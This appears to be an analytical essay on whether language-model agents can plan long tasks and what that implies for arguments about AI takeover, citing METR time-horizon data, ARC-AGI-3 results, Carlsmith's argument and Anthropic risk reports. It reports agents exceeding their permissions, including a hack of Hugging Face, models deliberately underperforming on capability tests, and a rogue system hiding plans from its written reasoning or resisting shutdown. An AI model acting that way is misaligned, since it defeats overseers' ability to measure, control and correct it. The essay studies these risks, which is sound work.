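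An agent's actions are easier to monitor than its thoughts. Kambhampati and colleagues separate an agent's trace from its tool calls, the commands it sends to other programs. A tool call has to be valid for the program that receives it, and some calls, such as deleting a file or sending money, can't be undone. A monitor can check a call before it goes through, whether or not the agent's explanation is honest.

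### Predictions that would separate the two accounts

The dispute is testable only if "retrieval" means relying on similarity to examples and a "general method" means one that works on any problem with the same rules.

| Test | What retrieval predicts | What a general method predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with rules invented after training | Accuracy falls as the rules become less familiar | Accuracy depends mainly on how hard the puzzle is |
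| Longer versions of a familiar puzzle | Accuracy drops sharply beyond the lengths seen in training | Accuracy declines at a rate that shorter puzzles would predict |
| Tasks that no program can check | Training on mathematics and code helps little | The improvement carries over |
| Changing an intermediate result inside the model | The answer stays the same or stops making sense | The answer changes to fit the new result |

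In the maze experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on mazes whose A* traces ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, and it solved 68 percent of new mazes in that range. If it made mistakes at a constant rate per token, it should have solved roughly 92 percent of mazes with traces under 1,000 tokens and 48 percent of those with traces of 4,000 to 4,500. It solved 73 percent of the shorter group and 16 percent of the longer one. It did worse than expected on easy mazes as well as hard ones, which suggests that it depended on the trace lengths it had trained on.

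Anthropic found evidence of a general method when it changed an intermediate step in Claude's computation. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude represented Texas internally and answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the answer became "Sacramento". Claude had presumably learned in training that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, but it was using the first fact to look up the second instead of repeating a stored answer to the whole question.

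Repeating Apple's puzzle experiments may be the most useful test of the strongest models. Kambhampati thinks those experiments exposed an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps a model can follow, and that newer training has extended it. Bubeck blames a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. If Kambhampati is right, newer models should still fail on long enough puzzles, even when they have plenty of tokens left.

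## Whether AI agents can carry out long plans in practice

Running a real project, unlike solving a formal puzzle whose rules are all given at the start, requires finding out how things work, noticing when a step has failed and deciding what to do next. AI agents can now do this on tasks that would take a skilled person days, as long as software can check the result. They do noticeably worse when success is a matter of judgment.

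### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known evidence on practical planning comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and that ran the CAPTCHA test on GPT-4 under its earlier name, ARC Evals. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed a measure called the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of finishing a task that would take a skilled person two hours.

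METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group estimates it:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. If two people take one hour and four hours, for example, the length is two hours. For some tasks, METR relies on an expert's estimate instead.
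2. An agent attempts each task six times, with a limit on time and tokens. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the tasks.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve can take this form, where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

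chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

It falls more slowly on long tasks than LeCun's compounding-error formula, which assumes the same chance of a fatal error at every step. The table compares the two for a model with a 40-hour horizon, with *b* set to 1 for illustration.

| Human time for the task | METR's kind of curve | Constant chance of a fatal error |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 99% | 99% |
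| 10 hours | 80% | 84% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 160 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 400 hours | 9% | 0.1% |

METR's repeated runs are evidence against LeCun's version of the argument. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In six attempts at each task that takes a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If fatal errors occurred at random, nearly all the tasks would have given mixed results, but GPT-5's failures were concentrated in particular tasks.

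The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also counts a thousand one-hour math problems as one-hour tasks, not as one long task, because a thousand people could do them separately. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

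### The latest horizons and how far to trust them

In early 2026 the longest measured horizon rose from about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, to about 12 hours, for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March Cotra, who now works at METR, thought this forecast was much too conservative.

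METR published a new version of its chart on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

The exact values are much less certain than the trend. Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The task suite used at the time, which METR (2026) introduced in January, had 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or longer. By February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated, meaning that the newest models failed too few tasks to show how much better they had become. METR later warned that any reading above 16 hours was unreliable. The full title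 of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that they "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates, because paying people to spend weeks on each one would be slow and expensive.

Outside analysts have checked how much the results depend on METR's methods. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

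Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger one. The chart probably exaggerates some of the earlier progress, when horizons were in that range. Horizons are now far beyond it, so this problem doesn't imply that recent progress is an illusion.

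METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and an answer that a program can mark. The people whose times METR used as the human baseline were new to the projects, so they worked more slowly than people who knew the projects would have. METR compares an eight-hour task to what a new hire could do in eight hours, which may be much less than an experienced employee does in a day.

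### Work that no program can mark

For its November update, METR added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI that METR's researchers could use, and the staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models of a year earlier. METR has only a few tasks that call for judgment, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them.

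METR saw the same weakness in tests of individual models. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. The tasks were too easy to show the limit of its abilities. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to pursue and which information mattered most. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

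Companies' own records show similar results. When OpenAI's staff delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finish 46 percent of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which reports on OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

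In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated what agents can do. On real work, the length of task that agents completed 80 percent of the time was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. These gaps are fair reasons to distrust the extrapolations. But Naam's 16 minutes isn't directly comparable with METR's work week, because an 80 percent horizon is always shorter than a 50 percent one. In the illustrative table above, it is a quarter as long.

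Naam's figure also makes OpenAI's 46 percent more impressive. If agents had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, an 80 percent success rate on 16-minute tasks would fall to between 4 and 19 percent on tasks of two to four hours. That is far below 46 percent, though the two figures may not describe exactly the same tasks. OpenAI's agents do better on long tasks than the compounding-error argument implies, even though they are less reliable on short ones than the benchmarks suggest.

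### Longer projects under human direction

OpenAI also gives agents longer jobs in its own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company had an "automated research intern" by September 2026. This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It presumably fails at many of these longer tasks, since agents finish fewer than half of the delegated tasks that take two to four hours. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, also under human supervision, by March 2028.

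Users have also reported that agents stay on course for much longer than they used to. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes testers using more than 20 billion tokens on the model before its release. They found that it could train models, debug whole systems and direct other agents, and that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single run. These early users were enthusiastic and had no comparison group, but a model that drifted off course after a few hundred steps could hardly have done this work.

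### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the successors to Chollet's grid puzzles, released ARC-AGI-3 in late March 2026 to test agents on 135 small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what each action does, work out the aim of the game and then reach it. At least two people without special training solved each game.

The leading models did very badly at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent, at a cost of around $10,000, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. The foundation then studied 160 recorded games, including the models' written reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the three kinds of error the foundation found.

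Most often, the models identified what individual actions did but couldn't combine those observations. In one game, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth move that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. But it never worked out that it had to line up the container before dipping it to reproduce a target picture.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 guessed that a game about combinations of keys was Breakout, the arcade game with a paddle and a wall of bricks, and wasted moves on that guess. At other times the models misidentified the game as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. Kambhampati's theory of approximate retrieval predicts this kind of mistake.

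The third error was winning without working out why. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that clicking teleported its character. The game required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the first level was simple enough to finish by accident. The model treated its success as confirmation, applied the same theory to the second level and got stuck clicking on targets.

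Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and stick to it. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to find the right one, but then kept adding alternatives when it should have acted.

These failures differ from those in Blocksworld, where the prompt gives the effect of every action and the difficulty is putting the actions in order. In ARC-AGI-3, the models mostly failed to learn what each action did. At least for these games, they lacked the kind of world model that LeCun says a planner needs.

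In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 99.9 percent on these games. In May there had been good evidence for the claim that language models can't work out unfamiliar rules by experiment, but four months later the claim was wrong about these games. The games are still much simpler than most real settings, with few possible actions, immediate responses and no opponents who change their behavior. But the three errors were evidently faults of particular models, and later training removed them or made them rare.

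### Whether step-by-step reasoning is greedy

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, give a more theoretical reason to expect agents to fail on long tasks. They argue that an agent that reasons step by step follows a greedy policy, meaning that at every point it takes the action that looks best right now:

greedy choice = the available action with the highest immediate score

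Suppose action A scores 5 points and makes no further points possible, while action B scores 1 point but makes a 20-point action possible on the next turn. A greedy agent takes A and ends with 5 points, while an agent that looks one step further takes B and ends with 21. The 20 could be any larger number, so there is no limit to how many points a greedy agent can miss. Wang and colleagues prove that this holds for any scoring rule that prefers one action to another, because someone can always design a situation in which the preferred action is the wrong one.

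Considering more options at once doesn't solve the problem. Beam search keeps only the partial plans with the highest scores so far. If it keeps three, then three dead ends with higher early scores are enough to push out the right plan. Wang and colleagues also prove that in some situations every step-by-step scorer gets nothing, while an agent that looks one step ahead does as well as possible.

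In their experiments, a model answered questions by following links through a network of facts. For example, to find the language people speak in the country where a certain novelist was born, the right first step is the link to the novelist's birthplace. A link from the novelist to "language of work" is tempting because the question is about a language. The researchers called such misleading links "myopic traps". Agents that chose one step at a time often fell into them at the first decision and rarely recovered. All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced the right first step, and all of them failed when the researchers forced the trap.

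The proposed remedy, FLARE, has the model simulate where each possible action might lead, use the results to choose its first step, take only that step, and then plan again. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, often did better with FLARE than the much larger GPT-4o did with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

The proofs are sound, but they apply only to agents whose scores ignore the future. If a score already reflects where an action is likely to lead, it is right to take the highest-scoring action. A strong chess player, having learned from the results of thousands of games, can often tell that a move is bad without working out why. Reinforcement learning can train a model in a similar way, because it rewards the model for how a whole attempt turns out. Wang and colleagues reply that such training does the planning in advance and leaves the agent unable to revise an early decision. That seems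 too strong for a reasoning model, which can write out two possible plans, work out that one would fail and choose the other before it acts.

The main experiments also used Llama 3.1 8B by default, which is far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The paper is better evidence about how to build an agent than about whether an agent can plan. It shows a weak model planning well once ordinary software makes it look ahead, although FLARE requires advance information about what each action will do. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 didn't have that information in ARC-AGI-3.

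### Agents that go beyond their permission

An agent that gets stuck on a task may try something it isn't permitted to do. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra is the more capable model, so the drop can't mean that it was worse at getting around obstacles, and a model that refrains from such conduct may still be capable of it. Whether a model can carry out these steps is a separate question from whether doing so shows that it has goals or drives of its own.

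### What "cannot plan" means for an agent

When Kambhampati's group said that GPT-4 couldn't plan, they meant that it couldn't reliably write a correct plan. An agent built from such a model can still complete long tasks, because it doesn't have to get everything right the first time.

METR's results for GPT-5 show how much checking an agent's work can help. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never on another third and sometimes on the rest. If it has an even chance on each attempt at the tasks where it sometimes succeeded, it completes half of all the tasks with one attempt at each. With four attempts at each and a program that can recognize a correct result, it completes about 65 percent. More attempts cannot raise this above about 67 percent, because it always fails on the remaining third. Those tasks require a better model, a better tool or help from a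 person.

Tools can also take over the parts of planning that a model does badly. An agent can keep notes in a file instead of remembering the state of a project, or run a program instead of predicting what it will do. The agent may therefore plan well even if its model works by approximate retrieval. So the failures of a model working without tools don't establish premise 3, that nothing built from language models will be able to plan.

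However, a check may test the wrong thing, so METR's reviewers have to look for agents that passed by cheating. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people must still check that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove. An accidental success can also mislead an agent, as it did Opus 4.7 in the game it won by clicking.

Repeated attempts also depend on being able to undo mistakes. An agent that breaks a program can restore the previous version and try again, but it usually can't take back a message to a suspicious stranger, who may warn other people. An agent would therefore probably do worse at long plans that depend on other people than its record on software suggests, because it would get fewer attempts and learn less from each failure.

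## What kind of planning a takeover would need

A takeover would be the kind of long project that AI agents are worst at, because people would resist it and many mistakes would be permanent. The argument's first premise, that a takeover needs an AI that plans, therefore looks plausible. How reassuring this is depends on how well the AI would have to plan and whether it would have to do all the planning itself.

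### Carlsmith's planning condition

Carlsmith builds the case for worrying about takeover from six claims:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand what power over people would bring them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or hacking.
2. Developers have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
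4. Some systems in use seek power and do enormous damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each claim gets a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and the overall risk is the product of the six probabilities. If nobody could ever build an AI that plans, the first probability would be zero, and so would the product.

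Carlsmith's account of how an AI disaster could overwhelm people's efforts to stop it depends on a system seeking power. A system that doesn't seek power can still do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't resist being switched off. People would probably notice the problem and correct it before it threatened everyone. To seek power as a means to something else, a system has to work out that power would help, which takes planning. Proof that AI systems will never plan would therefore be a strong objection to Carlsmith's argument.

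But the planning condition is easy to meet. The main example is a person planning a trip, who knows roughly which actions lead to which results and picks the ones that lead to a good result. An AI system qualifies if it does something similar enough that people can predict its behavior by treating it as planning in this way. It doesn't need a particular algorithm or long-term goals, it doesn't have to plan all the time, and it may have an objective only while it works on a task someone has given it. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, MuZero (a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game to plan its moves) and probably various self-driving cars, but not thermostats or forest fires.

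This standard largely avoids the dispute over whether language models plan or only imitate planning. Carlsmith points out that all complex thought consists of much simpler steps, so behavior that comes from rules of thumb may still resemble planning a trip. A model that works by approximate retrieval would meet the standard if its plans kept working as circumstances changed. It would not meet the standard if its plans usually failed, because anyone who assumed it was pursuing a goal would keep mispredicting its behavior.

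AlphaGo can plan, but it couldn't attempt a takeover because it models only the game of Go. A dangerous system would also need to know, about as well as people do, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and to use that knowledge in its plans. By 2023, language models had been trained on a great deal of text about such matters. As Bengio argued, the missing step was to combine the knowledge they had gained with AlphaGo's kind of planning.

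A planning deficit could also last because nobody wanted to fix it. Carlsmith took this possibility seriously in 2021. Some tasks, such as translating languages and classifying proteins, don't seem to require planning, specialized systems may need less of it, and fear of the risks might lead developers to choose safer designs. But planning is very useful, and training a system to do hard tasks might produce it as a by-product. AI companies now sell agents for work that takes many steps, so lack of demand is no longer a good reason to expect the deficit to last.

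### Tegmark's three routes

Carlsmith examined one version of the worry about AI and said there were others. In an interview with The Hub before the Munk Debate, where he argued alongside Bengio, MIT physicist Max Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out.

The first route is a rogue system that relentlessly pursues a goal that conflicts with human goals. Tegmark compared it to people who cut down a rainforest for money and drive some of its species extinct as a by-product. This is the route Carlsmith analyzes, and it requires advanced practical planning.

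The second is malicious use, which could happen even if an AI always obeyed its owner. Tegmark mentioned people who commit mass shootings and asked what one of them might do with a superintelligent AI. In that scenario, the killer gives a single order and the AI does all the planning. A weaker AI could still help a group that plans competently but lacks one technical skill, such as getting a laboratory procedure to work. If AIs planned poorly, malicious use would therefore be harder but still possible. Their poor planning would offer real protection against the many would-be killers who can't organize anything complicated.

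When The Hub asked LeCun about malicious people, he said that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have more powerful AI. This argument does not depend on whether AI can plan. It may hold for terrorist propaganda, which AI already helps remove from social media, but it is less convincing for a virus, because making a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes much longer than releasing the virus.

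The third route is competition, which doesn't require any AI to plan to take control. Companies that keep human workers lose to companies that replace them with AI, and Tegmark expected the same pressure to reach chief executives, generals and governments. People would end up with no control and no economic use. He called this the most obvious of the three routes and said people rarely discussed it.

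### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worked out the third route in detail. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence through small improvements in AI, "without any coordinated power-seeking".

Their argument begins with two reasons economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and the systems also need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income pays for labor. A café serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. A government that lives on workers' taxes has a reason to listen to them.

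If AI did the work more cheaply, companies and governments would no longer need people in this way. The deliberate controls would weaken too, since a strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers, and people without wages have little to spend. Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures that would push the change along:

- Companies that insist on close human oversight would be slower than their rivals.
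- Copying an AI system takes only computing power, while training a human expert takes years.
- Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but face few such costs for AI.
- People stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which leaves employers with fewer alternatives to AI.

Governments could try to protect people, but the companies that gained most from AI could use their profits to influence governments. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on dividends or public payments while a growing share of the economy serves purposes that no person chose. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford necessities.

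Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge one reason for doubt, which is that labor's share of American income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century despite a great deal of automation. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the more complex work, while AI may be able to do nearly all mental work. Their reply is a forecast about AI's abilities, including practical planning.

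Gradual disempowerment therefore still requires AI that can plan. An AI that can't manage a supply chain can't replace the people who do. If AI systems never learned practical planning, people would keep many of the jobs that require it, and the bargaining power those jobs give them. But ordinary work requires much less planning ability than outwitting humanity, and companies are openly trying to build AI that can do it.

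| Route | Planning the AI needs | Who could do the rest | Is it an AI takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue system | Practical planning over long periods, against resistance | Other programs, and people it pays or deceives | Yes |
| Malicious people | Perhaps none, if it only supplies expertise | The people using it | Only if the AI ends up in control |
| People outcompeted | Practical planning good enough for ordinary jobs | Companies and governments, each pursuing its own ends | Disputed |

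None of these routes requires the AI to be good at formal planning as such. Internal look-ahead matters most for a rogue system, which could use it to keep a plan out of its written reasoning.

### Whether the other routes count as takeover

A defender of the dismissal can object that the second and third routes are not takeovers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, treats them as a new class, separate from conventional accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and stresses that no single agent causes it in one defining event. People would willingly hand over each decision, and in the end perhaps no human or machine would be in control. A terrorist who killed everyone with an AI-designed virus would not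 put an AI in control either.

The objection is a reasonable point about the word "takeover", but it narrows the conclusion. If only a planning AI that seizes power counts, premise 1 is true by definition, and an inability to plan rules out only that kind of takeover. The public claims were broader. The Munk Debate was about whether AI poses an existential threat, and the University of Bath announced that language models pose none. Kulveit and colleagues call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe and think it could plausibly lead to extinction. Someone who wants to dismiss existential risk as a whole needs reasons that don't depend on planning to dismiss these routes, such as Mitchell's argument that society is resilient.

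### Systems that plan although their parts do not

Even for a rogue system, the argument's two premises are about different things. The "AI that plans" in premise 1 is whatever system acts in the world, while the language model in premise 2 is only one component, which Kambhampati's group mostly tested alone. If other parts of the system can make up for a component's failure, that failure doesn't show that the whole system will fail, just as a shopkeeper who is bad at arithmetic can still keep accurate accounts with a calculator.

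In Kambhampati and colleagues' LLM-Modulo framework, a language model proposes plans and external programs check them. They presented it as a correction to both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism about language models. They also argued that it keeps the correctness guarantees of classical planning without being limited to problems that classical planners can express. Anyone who uses their tests to support premise 2 also has to account for LLM-Modulo, because a system can plan even if its language model can't. Carlsmith explicitly allows for a planner made of many interacting parts, none of which plans in the relevant sense.

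LLM-Modulo doesn't quite meet Carlsmith's condition, because it returns a plan to the user and stops. To meet it, the system would also have to carry out its plans in pursuit of an objective. That requires a program that executes the approved steps and reports the results, which agents already have, and a goal, which a user can type in.

When Kambhampati's group had GPT-4 retry Blocksworld problems it had failed, feedback from a verifier let it solve most of them. So a system that includes a verifier can usually succeed even if its model often fails alone.

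### Planning where nobody knows the rules

The best reply to this argument is that verifiers exist only where somebody knows the rules. Blocksworld has a complete list of what each action requires and changes, but nobody can write such a list for bribing a general or calming a crowd. An opponent who learns of the plan can also change what its steps will achieve. Any verifier for such plans would therefore have to rely on guesses about what each step would do.

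A fallible checker is much less useful than a sound one. Take 100 plans, of which 10 would work. If the checker approves nine-tenths of the good plans and one-fifth of the bad ones, it approves 9 good plans and 18 bad ones:

share of approved plans that work = 9 / (9 + 18) = 33%

If the checker approved only one bad plan in a hundred, the share of approved plans that are good would rise to 91 percent. A conspirator who acts on a bad plan may expose the whole scheme.

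This is a strong reply to the claim that a 2023 chatbot with a verifier could have planned a takeover. Later agents' weaker results on work that no program can check also support this reply. But it isn't a good reason to expect lasting safety. People plan coups and wars without verifiers, relying on judgment and experience, and although many fail, some succeed. An AI would face the same uncertainty, so its chances would depend on the quality of its judgment, which could improve.

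People can also rearrange a setting until its rules are clear enough for a machine. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, describes how Waymo first deployed its self-driving cars within marked-off parts of suburban Phoenix, where new roads were laid out on a grid and the weather was reliably sunny. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

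Skorburg expects most attempts to make AI agents reliable to involve similar changes to human work. He thinks agents' unreliability protects people from a sudden takeover "for now", and he worries more about work being rebuilt than about AI rebelling. If he is right, efforts to work around AI's weaknesses could reduce human influence even while those weaknesses prevent a rogue system from taking over.

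### Inability as a temporary reason for safety

A planning deficit can be a good reason to think that a particular system is safe, even though it can't justify dismissing the risk in general. Bengio and colleagues use it as such a reason in their international survey, published in February 2026. The scenarios they considered include AI systems acquiring resources and resisting shutdown, according to Intelligibberish's summary of the survey, *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026). Systems at the time couldn't do this, but they were getting better at working autonomously and at long tasks, both of which loss of control would probably require.

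That judgment covers only systems that existed when it was made, and only what they could do, but the danger also depends on what systems would try to do. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the survey says that loss of control "becomes more likely if AI systems are 'misaligned'", meaning that their goals conflict with what their developers, their users or society want. A system's lack of ability is an especially valuable protection when nobody can be sure of its goals.

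AI companies now make detailed arguments of this kind about their own models. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic extended this conclusion to future models only within a stated scope, whereas Premise 3 of the dismissal covers any system that developers might soon build from language models or replace them with.

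In August 2026 Anthropic published a longer assessment, covering February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, points out that the assessment's rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low".

METR published its view of that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring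 was weaker than outsiders could tell.

Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions during the publication process.

Like people who dismiss the risk because language models can't plan, they are reassured by what AI can't do. But their claim about limited capability is broader than a claim that AI can't plan, and capability is a matter of degree. If limited capability is the main thing keeping the risk low, each improvement is a reason to reassess the risk.

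### How the reason wears out

Steady exponential progress can use up even a large safety margin quickly. Suppose a dangerous project would take a skilled person a certain length of time, and the tasks that AI can complete are much shorter:

time until the margin is gone = doubling time × log₂(length needed / length AI can manage)

METR's latest figures are a time horizon of a work week and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the margin would last about 20 months if the project needed 50 weeks of work. If the project were a hundred times larger, needing 5,000 weeks or about 100 people working for a year, the margin would last about 44 months, only two years longer.

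The calculation shows why a wide gap between one year's models and the planning a takeover would need is weak evidence about the models three years later. These figures don't predict when a takeover would happen. The trend could slow down, and a real takeover would require judgment about people, which METR's tasks mostly don't test and which may improve more slowly.

This reason for thinking a model is safe can also stop holding before the model is dangerous, because the tests no longer show what it can't do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had saturated, so the company still rated that risk "low", but with noticeably less conviction. AI research matters to takeover because models that speed it up could shorten the doubling time in the formula.

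In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its rating of the risk from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

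A low score is also poor evidence of inability if the model wasn't trying. Intelligibberish describes a test from the international survey in which researchers told models that a high score on a dangerous ability might lead to restrictions, and some models deliberately did worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore starts from the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The report acknowledges that the models might have more of these than the company believes, and that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

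For these reasons, a company has to make the case again for each substantially more capable model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, for the period from 16 February to 16 March. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months.

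To argue that a new model is safe because it is incapable of a takeover, a developer needs tests that the model still fails and evidence that it was really trying. Once a model passes the hardest tests anyone can devise, its developer needs a different reason to call it safe. The developer could try to show that the model wouldn't seek power, or that people would catch it and stop it if it did. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues weren't ready to rely mainly on either argument.
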